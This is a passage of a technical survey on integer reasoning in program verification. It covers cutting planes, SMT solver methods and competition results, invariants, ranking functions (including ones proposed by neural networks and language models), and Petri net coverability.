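We want to prove that at most one process is active, or x + y + z ≤ 1. Over the reals this is false, because (½, ½, ½) satisfies all three limits and has the sum 1.5. Tightening the limits one by one doesn't help, since they already have integer bounds and no common factors. Adding them, however, gives

2x + 2y + 2z ≤ 3.

Halving gives x + y + z ≤ 1.5, which we can round down to x + y + z ≤ 1. This cutting plane removes (½, ½, ½), and in this example it is also the property we wanted to prove.

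With four processes there are six limits, and each process appears in three of them. Adding all six gives 3(w + x + y + z) ≤ 6, so the sum is at most 2. Rounding can't tighten this bound because 2 is already an integer. But we can first derive a cutting plane for each group of three processes, limiting their sum to 1. Adding these four inequalities gives 3(w + x + y + z) ≤ 4, and dividing by 3 and rounding down gives the bound 1. We can continue like this to any number of processes.

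A solver does not have to guess which inequalities to add. Ralph Gomory showed in 1958 how to compute a cutting plane from the simplex equation of any variable with a fractional value. Václav Chvátal proved in 1973 that for a bounded region, finitely many rounds of cutting planes always produce the integer hull. The number of rounds can be large, though. Consider

x ≥ 0, x ≤ 200y and x ≤ 200 − 200y.

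The only integer solutions are (0, 0) and (0, 1), so x is always 0. The real region is a long triangle that reaches to (100, ½). Cutting planes take at least 100 rounds to remove every point with x > 0, even if each round adds every cutting plane that the current inequalities allow. Branch and bound needs only one split, into y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 1, because each case implies x ≤ 0. For the strip, by contrast, rounding worked immediately and branching never ended. Many solvers therefore combine the two methods, an approach called *branch and cut*.

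*A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* also mentions *cuts from proofs*, a method that splits on a sum of variables instead of a single variable. At the point (1/3, 0) of the strip, the constraint 3x − 3y ≥ 1 holds with equality. The equation 3x − 3y = 1 has no integer solution because 3 does not divide 1. From this proof, the solver derives the split "x − y ≤ 0 or x − y ≥ 1", and both cases fail.

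### Tests for divisibility and for cubes

Solvers also use tests that are quick enough to run before any splitting. A linear equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution exactly when the greatest common divisor of the coefficients divides the constant. In the query about the wall, x = y turns 2x + 3y = 12 into 5x = 12. Since 5 does not divide 12, this test would have made the split at 2.4 unnecessary.

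Several equations can pass the test separately but have no common integer solution. For example, x + y = 2z and x − y = 1 both pass, but their sum is 2x = 2z + 1, where one side is even and the other odd. A solver therefore eliminates variables from the equations before it tests them. For systems of only equations, this method is complete and runs in polynomial time.

Other tests look for an integer solution. *A Reduction from Unbounded Linear Mixed Arithmetic Problems into Bounded Problems* describes two existing tests that use cubes (squares, when there are two variables). A cube with edges of length 1 parallel to the axes always contains an integer point, which we can find by rounding each coordinate of its centre. If the whole cube lies in the region, so does this point.

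To find out whether such a cube fits, the solver tightens each inequality by half the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, which is the most the left-hand side can change between the centre and any other point of the cube. For the wider strip 1 ≤ 3x − 3y ≤ 8, this amount is (3 + 3)/2 = 3, so the centre must satisfy 4 ≤ 3x − 3y ≤ 5. One real solution is (4/3, 0), which rounds to (1, 0), and (1, 0) satisfies the original constraints.

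An integer solution may exist even if no cube of this size fits. With an upper limit of 3 instead of 8, the centre would have to satisfy 4 ≤ 3x − 3y ≤ 0, which is impossible, but (1, 0) is still a solution. The other test looks for the largest cube that fits and rounds its centre. Here the largest cube has edges of length 1/3. Its centre can be (2/3, 0), which rounds to the solution (1, 0), but it can also be (1/3, −1/3), which rounds to (0, 0), and (0, 0) is not a solution. Both tests run in polynomial time, and they always succeed if all directions are unbounded, because then a cube of any size fits.

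### Products of variables

No algorithm can decide all queries that multiply integer variables, so every method runs forever or answers "unknown" on some queries. Solvers use three main methods, which fail in different situations.

The most direct one puts branch and bound on top of a solver for real polynomials, such as one that uses cylindrical algebraic decomposition. Jovanović developed a method of this kind for the solver Yices2. Take the equation

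x² − 2y² = 1, with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1.

For y = 1, the real solver returns x = √3. The first split is on x. The case x ≤ 1 has no solution, and x ≥ 2 gives y = √1.5. The second split is on y. The case y ≤ 1 has no solution, and y ≥ 2 gives the integer solution x = 3, y = 2. If we change the 1 on the right-hand side to 0, however, the search never ends, because x² = 2y² has real solutions of every size but, since √2 is irrational, no positive integer solution. The method can therefore answer "unsatisfiable" only if the real solver refutes every case after finitely many splits, which always happens when there is no solution and all variables have finite ranges.

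*Incremental linearisation*, a method that Alessandro Cimatti, Alberto Griggio and others developed, replaces each product x·y with a new variable p and at first lets p take any value. The query

x ≥ 2, y ≥ 3 and x·y ≤ 5

becomes x ≥ 2, y ≥ 3 and p ≤ 5. A linear solver might propose x = 2, y = 3 and p = 0, which is wrong because 2·3 is 6. The solver then adds a linear fact about products that excludes this proposal. If x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 3, then (x − 2)(y − 3) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

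p ≥ 3x + 2y − 6.

With x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 3, the right-hand side is at least 6, which contradicts p ≤ 5, so one added fact proves that the query has no solution. An answer of "unsatisfiable" is always correct, because every added fact is true of real products. A solution is correct if all the products in it are right, but the solver may keep correcting proposals forever without finding one. The added facts also cannot exclude a real solution such as x = √2, y = 1 for x² = 2y², so the solver again needs splits or cutting planes to exclude it.

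*Translation to bits* avoids real numbers. The solver chooses a width, say 8 bits, represents each variable by 8 true-or-false variables, and writes out long multiplication as a logical formula. A SAT solver then searches for a solution. Intermediate results need extra bits, since otherwise 16·16 = 256 would wrap around to 0 and the solver could report a false solution. This method is good at finding solutions with small numbers. If it finds none, it has proved only that no solution fits in the chosen width, unless the program itself limits the variables to the same range. For example, the solution for 33 as a sum of three cubes requires 54 bits for each variable, including the sign, so a solver that stopped at 32 bits would miss it.

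### Certificates for "unsatisfiable"

Anyone can check a solution by substituting its numbers into the formula. An "unsatisfiable" answer has no numbers to substitute, and a solver error could make an unsafe program appear safe. Some solvers therefore also return a *certificate*, a proof in steps small enough for a much simpler program to check.

For linear inequalities over the reals, a certificate is a list of multipliers. By a theorem of Gyula Farkas, if a system has no real solution, we can multiply its inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them to get a contradiction such as 14 ≤ 12. The certificate for the wall contains one such list for each case:

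- For x ≥ 7, twice this inequality plus three times y ≥ 0 gives 2x + 3y ≥ 14, but 2x + 3y ≤ 12.
- For x = y and x ≤ 2, five times x ≤ 2 plus three times y ≤ x gives 2x + 3y ≤ 10, but 2x + 3y ≥ 12.
- For x = y and x ≥ 3, five times x ≥ 3 plus three times y ≥ x gives 2x + 3y ≥ 15, but 2x + 3y ≤ 12.

The checker does the additions and confirms that these cases cover everything. To accept the split at 2.4, it also needs the rule that every integer x satisfies x ≤ k or x ≥ k + 1. For a cutting plane, it needs another rule for rounding the bound when all coefficients are integers. It doesn't need the simplex method or any information about how the solver found the multipliers. The solvers cvc5 and veriT can write such proofs in a common format, Alethe, which a separate program, Carcara, checks.

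When constraints multiply variables together, how hard a certificate is to check depends on the solver's method. Incremental linearisation only adds instances of a few general facts, which are easy to check. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition is harder to check because the checker has to confirm that no polynomial changes sign within a cell, which requires much of the theory behind the method. Certificates can also be very long, even without such products. If every unsatisfiable query in linear integer arithmetic had a short certificate, NP would equal co-NP, which most researchers doubt.

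A certificate applies only to the formula, not to the program. If a verifier replaces integer division with exact division, as in the earlier example with 3/2, the solver can return a valid certificate for a formula that describes a different program.

### Competition results

Developers of SMT solvers compare them every year at the International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition on thousands of formulas, many from verification tools. SMT-COMP (2025) published its results on 11 August 2025. Each solver had 20 minutes per formula. It had to return a solution in the model validation track and an *unsat core* in other tracks, such as SMT-COMP's *QF_LIA (Unsat Core Track)* (2025). QF_LIA stands for quantifier-free linear integer arithmetic, and the N in QF_NIA stands for non-linear. An unsat core is a subset of the formula's constraints that has no solution. It shows where the contradiction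 lies but, unlike a certificate, does not prove it.

SMT-COMP's *QF_LIA (Single Query Track)* (2024) and *QF_NIA (Single Query Track)* (2024) each contained some formulas with a solution and some without, so the solvers had to determine which formulas had solutions.

| Formulas over the integers | Task | Most solved | Next | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | return a solution | OpenSMT, 3,975 of 4,158 | Yices2, 3,870 | SMT-COMP 2025 |
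| linear | return an unsat core | Yices2, 949 of 964 | SMTInterpol, 933 | SMT-COMP 2025 |
| linear | decide | OpenSMT, 4,514 of 4,825 | cvc5, 4,450 | SMT-COMP 2024 |
| non-linear | return a solution | Yices2, 6,673 of 7,516 | cvc5, 6,221 | SMT-COMP 2025 |
| non-linear | return an unsat core | Yices2, 2,160 of 2,477 | cvc5, 1,978 | SMT-COMP 2025 |
| non-linear | decide | Z3-alpha, 9,755 of 12,274 | Yices2, 8,556 | SMT-COMP 2024 |
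| linear, with quantifiers | decide | Z3-alpha, 234 of 300 | cvc5, 223 | SMT-COMP 2025 |
| non-linear, with quantifiers | return an unsat core | cvc5, 140 of 159 | SMTInterpol, 5 | SMT-COMP 2025 |

The best solvers handled 94% to 98% of the quantifier-free linear formulas. Some of these formulas took too long, even though the theory is decidable. The best solvers also handled 79% to 89% of the quantifier-free non-linear formulas, whose theory is undecidable. For linear formulas with quantifiers, the best result was 78%.

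The ranking also depends on the time available. OpenSMT found the most solutions for linear formulas but used about 4.5 times as much processor time as Yices2, which came first under a 24-second limit. More hardware does not always help. According to SMT-COMP, the winner of the parallel track for linear formulas, SMTS, solved 19 of 44 while keeping about 127 processors busy on average. In SMT-COMP's *QF_NIA (Parallel Track)* (2025), which covers nonlinear formulas, the best solver solved 21 of 44.

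Solvers rarely make errors, but they do occur. In SMT-COMP's track for unsat cores of non-linear formulas with quantifiers, UltimateEliminator+MathSAT had an error score of 2, and the other solvers in the table all had 0.

These percentages do not measure a solver's chance of success on a new problem, because many of the non-linear formulas come from tools that prove termination. Such formulas often have solutions with small numbers, which translation to bits can find quickly.

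## Invariants and termination proofs for programs with integer variables

A solver decides one formula about finitely many variables, but a program with a loop can take any number of steps. An inductive invariant is a condition that is true at the start and stays true after each step, so it holds however many steps the program takes. To prove that a loop stops, a verifier uses a ranking function, a quantity that has a lower limit and falls by at least a fixed amount at every step. Tools usually search for invariants and ranking functions over the real numbers. What they find is also valid for integers, but the search can miss proofs that work only for integers.

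### From one step to every run

Suppose the car park charges 3 euros per car. The program stores i, the number of cars inside, and s, the takings in euros, and both start at 0. When a car drives up and i < 10, the program adds 1 to i and 3 to s. Otherwise it changes nothing. The cash box has room for 30 one-euro coins, so we want to prove that s never exceeds 30.

The condition s ≤ 30 is true in every run, but it is not an inductive invariant. It allows the state i = 0, s = 30, and one step from there leads to s = 33. No run reaches that state, but s ≤ 30 alone does not exclude it. A stronger condition does:

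s ≤ 3i and i ≤ 10.

This condition passes all three checks:

- At the start, 0 ≤ 3·0 and 0 ≤ 10.
- If s ≤ 3i and i ≤ 9, then s + 3 ≤ 3(i + 1) and i + 1 ≤ 10.
- If s ≤ 3i and i ≤ 10, then s ≤ 30.

The condition is therefore an inductive invariant that proves the property. A solver for the reals can do all three checks once we tighten i < 10 to i ≤ 9.

### Finding an invariant with Farkas' lemma

A tool can find such a condition by fixing its form and treating the coefficients as unknowns. Suppose we already know that i ≤ 10 and want numbers a and c that make s ≤ a·i + c an invariant. This is difficult because the second check must hold for infinitely many states.

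*Farkas' lemma* removes this "for all". The certificates for "unsatisfiable" used it to derive a contradiction, but it also applies to any other linear conclusion. If a list of linear inequalities has a real solution, another linear inequality follows from the list over the reals exactly when we can multiply the listed inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them to get the new inequality, or the same one with a tighter bound.

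For a step of the program, the assumptions are s − a·i ≤ c and i ≤ 9. The conclusion should be s + 3 ≤ a(i + 1) + c, which we can rewrite as s − a·i ≤ a + c − 3. With multipliers λ and μ for the two assumptions, comparing the two sides gives

- λ = 1 from the coefficient of s;
- −λa + μ = −a from the coefficient of i, so μ = 0;
- λc + 9μ ≤ a + c − 3 from the bounds, so a ≥ 3.

The initial state requires c ≥ 0. The property s ≤ 30 must follow from s − a·i ≤ c and i ≤ 10. The multipliers must be 1 and a, which gives c + 10a ≤ 30. Only a = 3 and c = 0 meet all these requirements, so the lemma directly gives s ≤ 3i.

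The remaining unknowns, the coefficients and the multipliers, are all real numbers. In general they appear in products such as λa, because the invariant we want is also one of the assumptions, so the search needs a solver for real polynomials even though the program only adds. The lemma also covers only what follows over the reals. For an integer x, 2x ≥ 1 implies x ≥ 1, but no multiplier derives the second inequality from the first.

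### Polyhedral abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation finds invariants by running the program on whole sets of states. In 1978, Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs introduced a version that describes each set as a *convex polyhedron*, defined by linear inequalities. For the car park, the analysis starts with the single point i = 0, s = 0. After at most one step, the program is either still at that point or at i = 1, s = 3. The smallest convex region that contains both points is the line segment with s = 3i and 0 ≤ i ≤ 1, which includes non-integer states such as i = 1/2, s = 3/2. The analysis thus applies a real relaxation at every step. After at most two steps, the segment extends to i = 2.

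This process might never end in a program without a limit, so the analysis extrapolates. *Widening* compares two successive regions and keeps only the inequalities that are true of both. Here it keeps s = 3i and i ≥ 0 but drops i ≤ 1. This produces an inductive invariant without guessing, but the invariant has no upper limit on i, so it cannot prove s ≤ 30.

A common remedy is to apply the program's step to the widened region to try to shrink it. This fails for the car park because the program changes nothing when i ≥ 10, so each state that widening wrongly added leads to itself. Monniaux shows the same failure for the index of a circular buffer, which counts from 0 to 9 and returns to 0 but stays unchanged in some rounds. He also points out that knowing more about the starting state can make the result worse. If the car park may start anywhere on the segment with s = 3i and 0 ≤ i ≤ 10, no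 step leaves the segment, so the analysis needs no widening. It then proves s ≤ 30, although the program has more possible runs.

Another remedy is to widen only as far as the next constant that the program compares with i. For the car park, the analysis tries 9 and then 10, where the region stops growing. Monniaux notes that this does not work in general if the program computes the limit instead of containing it as a constant. His own method avoids widening and uses quantifier elimination over the reals to compute exactly the smallest invariant of a chosen linear shape.

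Convex regions can also add unwanted integers. In another of Monniaux's examples, a program sets x to 1 if x > 0 and to −1 otherwise. It then sets x to 2 if x = 0, but x is never 0 at that point. The smallest interval containing −1 and 1 also contains 0, so an ordinary analysis reports that x may end up as 2. Taking the integer hull does not remove 0, since 0 is an integer. The analysis has to keep the two cases separate, as Monniaux's method does.

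### Linear ranking functions

Invariants prove safety properties, but "this loop eventually stops" is a liveness property. The usual proof is a *linear ranking function*, a linear expression f in the program's variables that meets two conditions:

- f ≥ 0 whenever the loop takes another step;
- each step lowers f by at least 1.

From a state where f is k, the loop can take at most k + 1 steps. Over the reals, it matters that f decreases by at least a fixed amount at each step, because values such as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on decrease forever without going below 0. If f takes only integer values, every decrease is already at least 1.

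Farkas' lemma works even better here than for invariants. The assumptions are the loop's condition and assignments, whose coefficients we know, and the unknown coefficients of f occur only in the conclusions. No two unknowns are multiplied, so linear programming finds f in polynomial time if it exists over the reals. Several groups discovered this independently. Like other real relaxations, the method is sound for integer programs.

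Some papers also called the method complete. According to Ben-Amram and Genaim, this gave the false impression that the problem was solved for integers as well. Their counterexample is the loop

while x₂ ≤ x₁ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1: set x₂ to x₂ − 2x₁ + 1.

If x₁ and x₂ are both ½, the new value of x₂ is ½ − 1 + 1 = ½, so the loop runs forever and has no ranking function of any kind over the reals. The two conditions describe the same region as the earlier integer hull example, where x₁ is at least 1 at every integer point. This makes f = x₁ + x₂ − 1 a ranking function over the integers. It is at least 0 whenever the second condition holds, and each step lowers it by 2x₁ − 1, which is at least 1. Starting from x₁ = x₂ = 3, for example, x₂ goes from 3 to −2 to −7 while f goes from 5 to 0 to −5, and the loop stops.

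The point (½, ½) is the only real state from which this loop never stops. If x₁ is less than ½, the two conditions cannot both hold, and if x₁ is greater than ½, every step lowers x₂ by the same positive amount. The method fails because of this one state, even though no integer program can reach it.

### How the integer hull restores completeness

We can treat each step of a loop as a point whose coordinates are the values of the variables before and after the step. The loop's condition and assignments then describe a polyhedron of such points, and the two requirements on f are linear inequalities that every point in the polyhedron must satisfy. If the polyhedron equals its integer hull, f meets the requirements for all real steps exactly when it meets them for all integer steps. We therefore get a complete method for integers by computing the integer hull and then using linear programming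 as before.

For the loop above, the hull adds only x₁ ≥ 1, which removes the point (½, ½). The loop with integer division is similar:

while 4x ≥ y and y ≥ 1: set x to (2x + 1)/5.

The relaxed division allows x to stay at ¼ forever if y is 1. The hull adds the constraints x′ ≤ x − 1 and x − 3x′ ≤ 1, where x′ is the new value of x. Together these imply x ≥ 1, so x − 1 is a ranking function.

Computing the hull can take exponential time, but many loops do not need it. A loop does not need it if all assignments are linear with integer coefficients, so that integer states lead only to integer states, and the loop's condition describes a region that already equals its hull. Difference constraints with integer bounds describe such regions. So do conditions in which every inequality has the form "sum ≤ 0", because we can scale up any rational solution until all its coordinates are integers. If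 the condition splits into independent pairs of variables, as in the first loop, computing the hull takes only polynomial time.

Ben-Amram and Genaim proved that the general problem is *coNP-complete*, which means that a short certificate exists whenever the answer is no, and that the problem is at least as hard as all others with this feature. Their proof of hardness turns a system of inequalities into a loop. For the equation 2x − 2y = 1, which has no integer solution, the loop is

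while 2x − 2y ≤ 1 + z₁, 2y − 2x ≤ −1 + z₂, z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0: set z₁ and z₂ to 0.

If the equation had an integer solution, the loop could start there with z₁ = z₂ = 0 and repeat the same state forever. Since it has none, z₁ or z₂ must be at least 1 whenever the loop takes a step. The step sets both to 0, after which the loop stops, so z₁ + z₂ is a ranking function. The same construction works for any system, so an algorithm that decides whether a ranking function exists also decides whether the system has an integer solution. The problem stays hard even if all numbers come from a small range.

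A certificate for "no" is a short list of integer steps, and of directions in which steps continue without limit, that together rule out every linear function. With n variables, n + 2 entries are enough. Take the loop

while x ≥ 0: set x to x + y and y to y − 1,

where both assignments use the old y. Suppose f = px + qy + r were a ranking function. It has to be at least 0 for x = 0 and every negative y, however large in size, so q ≤ 0. The step from (0, −k) to (−k, −k − 1) lowers f by pk + q, and this must be at least 1 for every large k, so p ≥ 0. But the step from (0, 1) to (1, 0) lowers f by q − p, which cannot be positive. So no linear ranking function exists.

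### Loops that need more than one function

The last loop still always stops. First y falls until it is negative, and from then on x falls. The pair ⟨y + 1, x⟩ expresses this as a *multiphase* ranking function, where each expression takes over when the one before it has become negative. *On Multiphase-Linear Ranking Functions* (Ben-Amram and Genaim, 2018) proves that a loop with such a function and no branches takes a number of steps at most proportional to the size of its starting values, even though the variables can grow much faster. From x = 0 and y = 100, x climbs to 5,050, but the loop stops after 202 steps.

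A loop with several branches may need a *lexicographic* ranking function, in which a later component may rise whenever an earlier one falls, as the minutes of a countdown do when the hours fall. Alan Turing used one in an early demonstration of how to verify a program. Ben-Amram and Genaim (2015), in *Complexity of Bradley-Manna-Sipma Lexicographic Ranking Functions*, studied a version in which each branch has its own component that must fall, while earlier components must not rise. The number of components matters because, if each is bounded by a linear expression in the input, d components bound the running time by a polynomial of degree d. Finding a function with the fewest components is harder than finding one with any number.

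| Does the loop have this kind of ranking function? | Over the rationals | Over the integers |
|---|---|---|
| linear | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| multiphase, with a given limit on the number of phases (loops without branches) | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| lexicographic, with any number of components | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| lexicographic, with at most two components | NP-complete | complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP |
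| linear, for a given starting condition | at least PSPACE-hard | at least EXPSPACE-hard |

For the multiphase and lexicographic functions, too, computing the integer hull first makes the rational method complete for integers.

### What a starting condition costs

The methods so far look for a function that works from every state, which is sometimes too much to ask. The loop

while x > 0: set x to x − y

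runs forever if y is 0. If the program sets y to 1 before the loop, x is a ranking function, but the proof also needs the invariant y = 1. A tool that ignores the starting condition finds nothing.

Ben-Amram (2014), in *The Hardness of Finding Linear Ranking Functions for Lasso Programs*, proved the lower bounds in the last row of the table. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXPSPACE-hard means the same for an exponential amount. He constructed loops over the rationals whose variables start at 0 or 1 and whose constraints restrict them to those two values. Such loops can simulate every program with true-or-false variables, so working over the rationals no longer makes the problem easy. For the integers, the problem is at least as hard as reachability in Petri nets, which model concurrent systems by counting tokens. At the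 time, nobody knew whether an algorithm existed for either case.

These bounds apply even if the function is given and only has to be checked, because its correctness depends on which states the program can reach. Tools therefore look only for a function together with an inductive invariant that supports it. If the invariant may be any convex polyhedron, deciding whether such a pair exists is still PSPACE-hard over the integers. Aaron Bradley, Zohar Manna and Henny Sipma showed that exponential time is enough if the number of inequalities in the invariant is fixed, but their result covers only the reals.

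### Certificates proposed by a neural network

Checking a proposed invariant or ranking function is usually much easier than finding one, and the check does not depend on how it was found. The search can therefore use a neural network, which offers no guarantees, as long as a sound solver checks the result.

*Neural Termination Analysis* (2021) trains a network as a ranking function for a program. The network uses ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so it can be encoded in linear real arithmetic for an SMT solver. The solver checks that the network's output falls by at least some δ > 0 between any two successive visits to the start of the loop. The check needs supporting invariants, which the method finds by collecting conditions from the program's text and keeping those the solver can prove invariant.

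*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to chip designs, whose registers hold a fixed number of bits. A typical property is that a buffer becomes full again and again. A violation is a run in which, after some point, the buffer is never full. The method runs the chip alongside an automaton that tracks a possible violation and would visit certain marked states infinitely often if the violation were real. A neural network assigns a number to each combined state. If this number never rises from one step to the next, and falls at every step from a marked state, then no violation exists, because there are only finitely many states and the number cannot fall infinitely often without rising.

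The network is trained with real numbers and then checked with integers. It has two hidden layers with 8 and 5 neurons, and training continues until no step in a set of random runs breaks the rules. The method then multiplies the weights by a power of 2 and rounds them to integers, so that the network, like the chip, computes with fixed-width integers. The solver Bitwuzla searches all possible steps for one that breaks the rules. Rounding may spoil a function that was correct over the reals, but it cannot produce a false proof, because Bitwuzla checks the rounded network. If the solver finds a bad step, the method adds it to the training data and tries again, which was necessary in only four tasks.

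The learned method solved 180 of 194 tasks, with a limit of five hours per task. A commercial tool solved 156, and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC solved 117 and 57. But the tasks are variants of only ten designs, and the learned method's lead over the commercial tool comes entirely from three of them. On a video controller, the learned method solved none of the 10 tasks because training got stuck, while the commercial tool solved all 10. On a serial transmitter with little arithmetic, the other tools finished in less than a second, while the learned method took a few minutes.

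*Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach to verifying hardware, in which one neural network represents both a ranking function and an inductive invariant. This approach finds the network's weights by solving linear programs in which some variables must be integers, so it needs no sample runs.

RAINFALL is a tool for C programs that uses a language model to generate the ranking function. The model fills four marked slots in the program with code that records the function's value before and after each step, and with assertions that the value falls and has a lower bound. This turns termination into a safety property that UAutomizer, an ordinary verifier, can check. Because the recorded values are integers, the assertion that the value falls only needs to state that the new value is smaller than the old one.

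One of their examples is

while x > 0: set x to x − y and y to y + 1.

RAINFALL first compares the model's code with the original, because a model may replace x − y by x − 1, which makes the proof easy but changes the program. It then checks that no required assertion is missing. A proposal that passes both checks can still be wrong. The two-phase function ⟨−y, x − 2⟩, for example, fails because at x = 1 and y = 1 both expressions are −1 but the loop takes another step. UAutomizer returns this state as a counterexample, RAINFALL passes it to the model, and the corrected proposal ⟨−y, x⟩ succeeds.

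RAINFALL with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash proved termination for 333 of 358 terminating C programs, 302 of them with only one query. PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category of the 2026 software verification competition SV-COMP, proved 311, and UAutomizer proved 283 without a language model. RAINFALL and PROTON together proved 346. The number of proofs depended on the model, ranging from 138 with Qwen-Plus to 163 with GPT-5.5 on a subset of 170 programs. RAINFALL with DeepSeek failed on nine programs in this subset, at least three of them because UAutomizer could not confirm a correct ranking function within its 60-second limit.

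These numbers may be too favourable for new programs. The 358 programs come from two public collections, so the models may have seen them in training. The collections also partly overlap, and each program has only one loop. Li and colleagues also ignore integer overflow, so their proofs are about integers of unlimited size. For such integers, the loop "while x ≤ 255: set x to x + 1" has the ranking function 255 − x. If x is an unsigned 8-bit number, the same loop never stops, because 255 + 1 wraps around to 0. The check by Giacobbe and colleagues would reject this ranking function, since their solver computes with the same number of bits as the chip.

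## Concurrent systems modelled by counting tokens

A server may run any number of copies of the same program, called threads, at once. The threads share some variables, and a typical safety property is that two threads never write to the same file at the same time. The methods for loops in the previous section need a fixed list of variables, but here each new thread adds more. A verifier can avoid this problem by storing only how many threads are at each point of the program.

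### Petri nets and coverability

The result is a *Petri net*. It has *places*, each holding some number of *tokens*, and *transitions*, each of which removes fixed numbers of tokens from some places and adds fixed numbers to others. A transition can fire only if every place holds at least as many tokens as the transition removes from it. The state of the net is a *marking*, which lists the number of tokens in every place.

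Suppose that a thread must hold a lock while it writes to a file. The net has three places, for idle threads, the free lock and writing threads. In this order, the starting marking for n threads is (n, 1, 0). There are two transitions:

- "enter" removes one idle thread and the free lock, and adds one writing thread;
- "leave" removes one writing thread, and adds one idle thread and the free lock.

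A marking is bad if it has at least two writing threads, whatever the other threads are doing. *Coverability* is the question of whether a net can get from its starting marking to one with at least as many tokens in every place as a given target, which here is (0, 0, 2). Many safety properties of concurrent systems reduce to coverability, as Blondin, Finkel and colleagues (2015) explain in *Approaching the Coverability Problem Continuously*. *Reachability* is the stricter question of whether the net can reach the target exactly.

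### What exact answers cost

Both questions are decidable. *Occam's Razor Applied to the Petri Net Coverability Problem* (Geffroy, Leroux and Sutre, 2016) traces the first algorithm for coverability to Richard Karp and Raymond Miller in 1969. Richard Lipton then showed that every algorithm needs at least exponential space, and Charles Rackoff showed that exponential space is enough, so coverability is *EXPSPACE-complete*. Rackoff proved that if any run covers the target, some run of at most doubly exponential length covers it. A program can look for such a run in exponential space because it needs to store only the current marking and a step counter.

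Reachability is far harder. Ernst Mayr proved it decidable in 1981, but in 2015 Blondin and colleagues could place its complexity only between exponential space and a much larger class. *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Elementary* (2018) showed that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. Jérôme Leroux and Sylvain Schmitz proved an upper bound in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019). Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski proved a matching lower bound in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021), as Leroux did independently.

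"Ackermann" refers to a sequence of functions. Let F₀(x) = x + 1, and to compute Fₖ₊₁(x), start from x and apply Fₖ x + 1 times. Then F₁(x) = 2x + 1, F₂ grows exponentially, and F₃(2) has more than 120 million digits. For reachability, the index k also has to grow with the size of the net.

The bounds are lower for a fixed number of counters. Recent results use vector addition systems, which are essentially Petri nets whose transitions add a fixed list of integers to the counters. *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (Chen, Fu and Zheng, 2026) showed that polynomial space is enough to decide reachability with four counters. *Reachability in Five-Dimensional Vector Addition Systems Is PSPACE-Complete* (Chen, Fu and Fu, 2026) extended this to five. For six, the best known bound is at the level of F₃. Reachability becomes undecidable if a Petri net also has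 two arcs that test whether a place is empty, according to *Decidability Issues for Petri Nets* (2024).

### Firing a fraction of a time

In a *continuous Petri net*, a transition may fire by any amount q ≥ 0 if each place holds at least q times the tokens that a full firing would remove. It then removes and adds q times the usual numbers of tokens. As with other real relaxations, if the continuous net cannot cover a target, the ordinary net cannot either.

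Estíbaliz Fraca and Serge Haddad proved that reachability in continuous nets takes only polynomial time. A marking m is reachable from m₀ exactly when we can choose an amount x(t) ≥ 0 for every transition t that meets three conditions:

- State equation: adding x(t) times the effect of each transition to m₀ gives m.
- Forward condition: from m₀, some run uses exactly the transitions with x(t) > 0, each by some positive amount.
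- Backward condition: the same is true from m if every transition runs in reverse.

The state equation already proves the lock correct. The number of free locks plus the number of writing threads starts at 1, and neither "enter" nor "leave" changes it, so for every n, two threads can never be writing at once.

To test the forward condition, we mark the places that hold tokens at the start. If a transition takes tokens only from marked places, it can fire by a tiny amount without emptying any of them, and we mark the places it adds tokens to. We repeat this until nothing changes. The three conditions together are sufficient because the net can begin with tiny firings that put something in every place it uses. The backward condition provides a similar ending. In between, none of these places is empty, so the net can fire the remaining amounts in many small rounds.

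Satisfying the state equation does not guarantee that a marking is reachable. For example, a net may start with no keys and have a transition that removes one key and adds two. Setting x = 1 satisfies the state equation for reaching one key, but the transition can never fire because it needs a key first, so the forward condition fails.

In the other, two waiting threads meet, then one finishes and one keeps waiting. If the net starts with one waiting thread, x = 1 satisfies the state equation for reaching no waiting threads and one finished thread. The continuous net can fire the transition by ½, then ¼, then ⅛ and so on, which halves the waiting amount each time but never brings it to 0. The backward condition fails because the reversed transition needs a waiting thread and the target has none.

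### A run made of halves

The relaxation still accepts runs that are impossible in the original system. Suppose threads can start work only in pairs, so a transition removes two waiting threads and adds two active ones. With only one waiting thread, the original net cannot fire this transition, but the continuous net can fire it by ½, which removes one waiting thread and adds one active thread. All three conditions hold, so the state with one active thread is a spurious counterexample.

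*Verifying generalised and structural soundness of workflow nets via relaxations* (Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt, 2022) shows that the continuous net can get from m to m′ if and only if, for some positive integer b, the ordinary net can get from b·m to b·m′. Here b is 2, since two waiting threads can become two active ones. The spurious counterexample is therefore a real run of a system twice the size. If a system may start with any multiple of its tokens, every violation in the continuous net corresponds to a real one. This does not apply to the net with the lock, because doubling all tokens would create a second lock.

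### Pruning a backward search

A verifier can combine the relaxation with an exact search. The classical search runs backwards from the target. Extra tokens never prevent a transition from firing, so if one marking can lead to a violation, every larger marking can too. The search therefore has to store only the smallest such markings.

For the lock, the search starts with (0, 0, 2). The smallest marking from which "enter" leads there is (1, 1, 1), and another step back gives (2, 2, 0). Stepping back through "leave" adds nothing new. The start (n, 1, 0) has fewer tokens than each of these three markings in at least one place, so the program is safe. The search always ends, by Dickson's lemma, but the number of stored markings can grow doubly exponentially.

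QCover, the tool that Blondin and colleagues built, discards each new marking that the continuous net cannot cover from the initial marking. This misses no violations, because if a real run leads to the target, the continuous net can follow the same run and so cover every marking that the search needs to find it. If the continuous net can cover a marking that the real net cannot, QCover keeps the marking and continues. In the example with pairs, it keeps the target of one active thread and goes back one step to two waiting threads. The continuous net has only one token in total, so it cannot cover this marking. QCover discards the marking, has nothing left to examine and correctly answers "safe".

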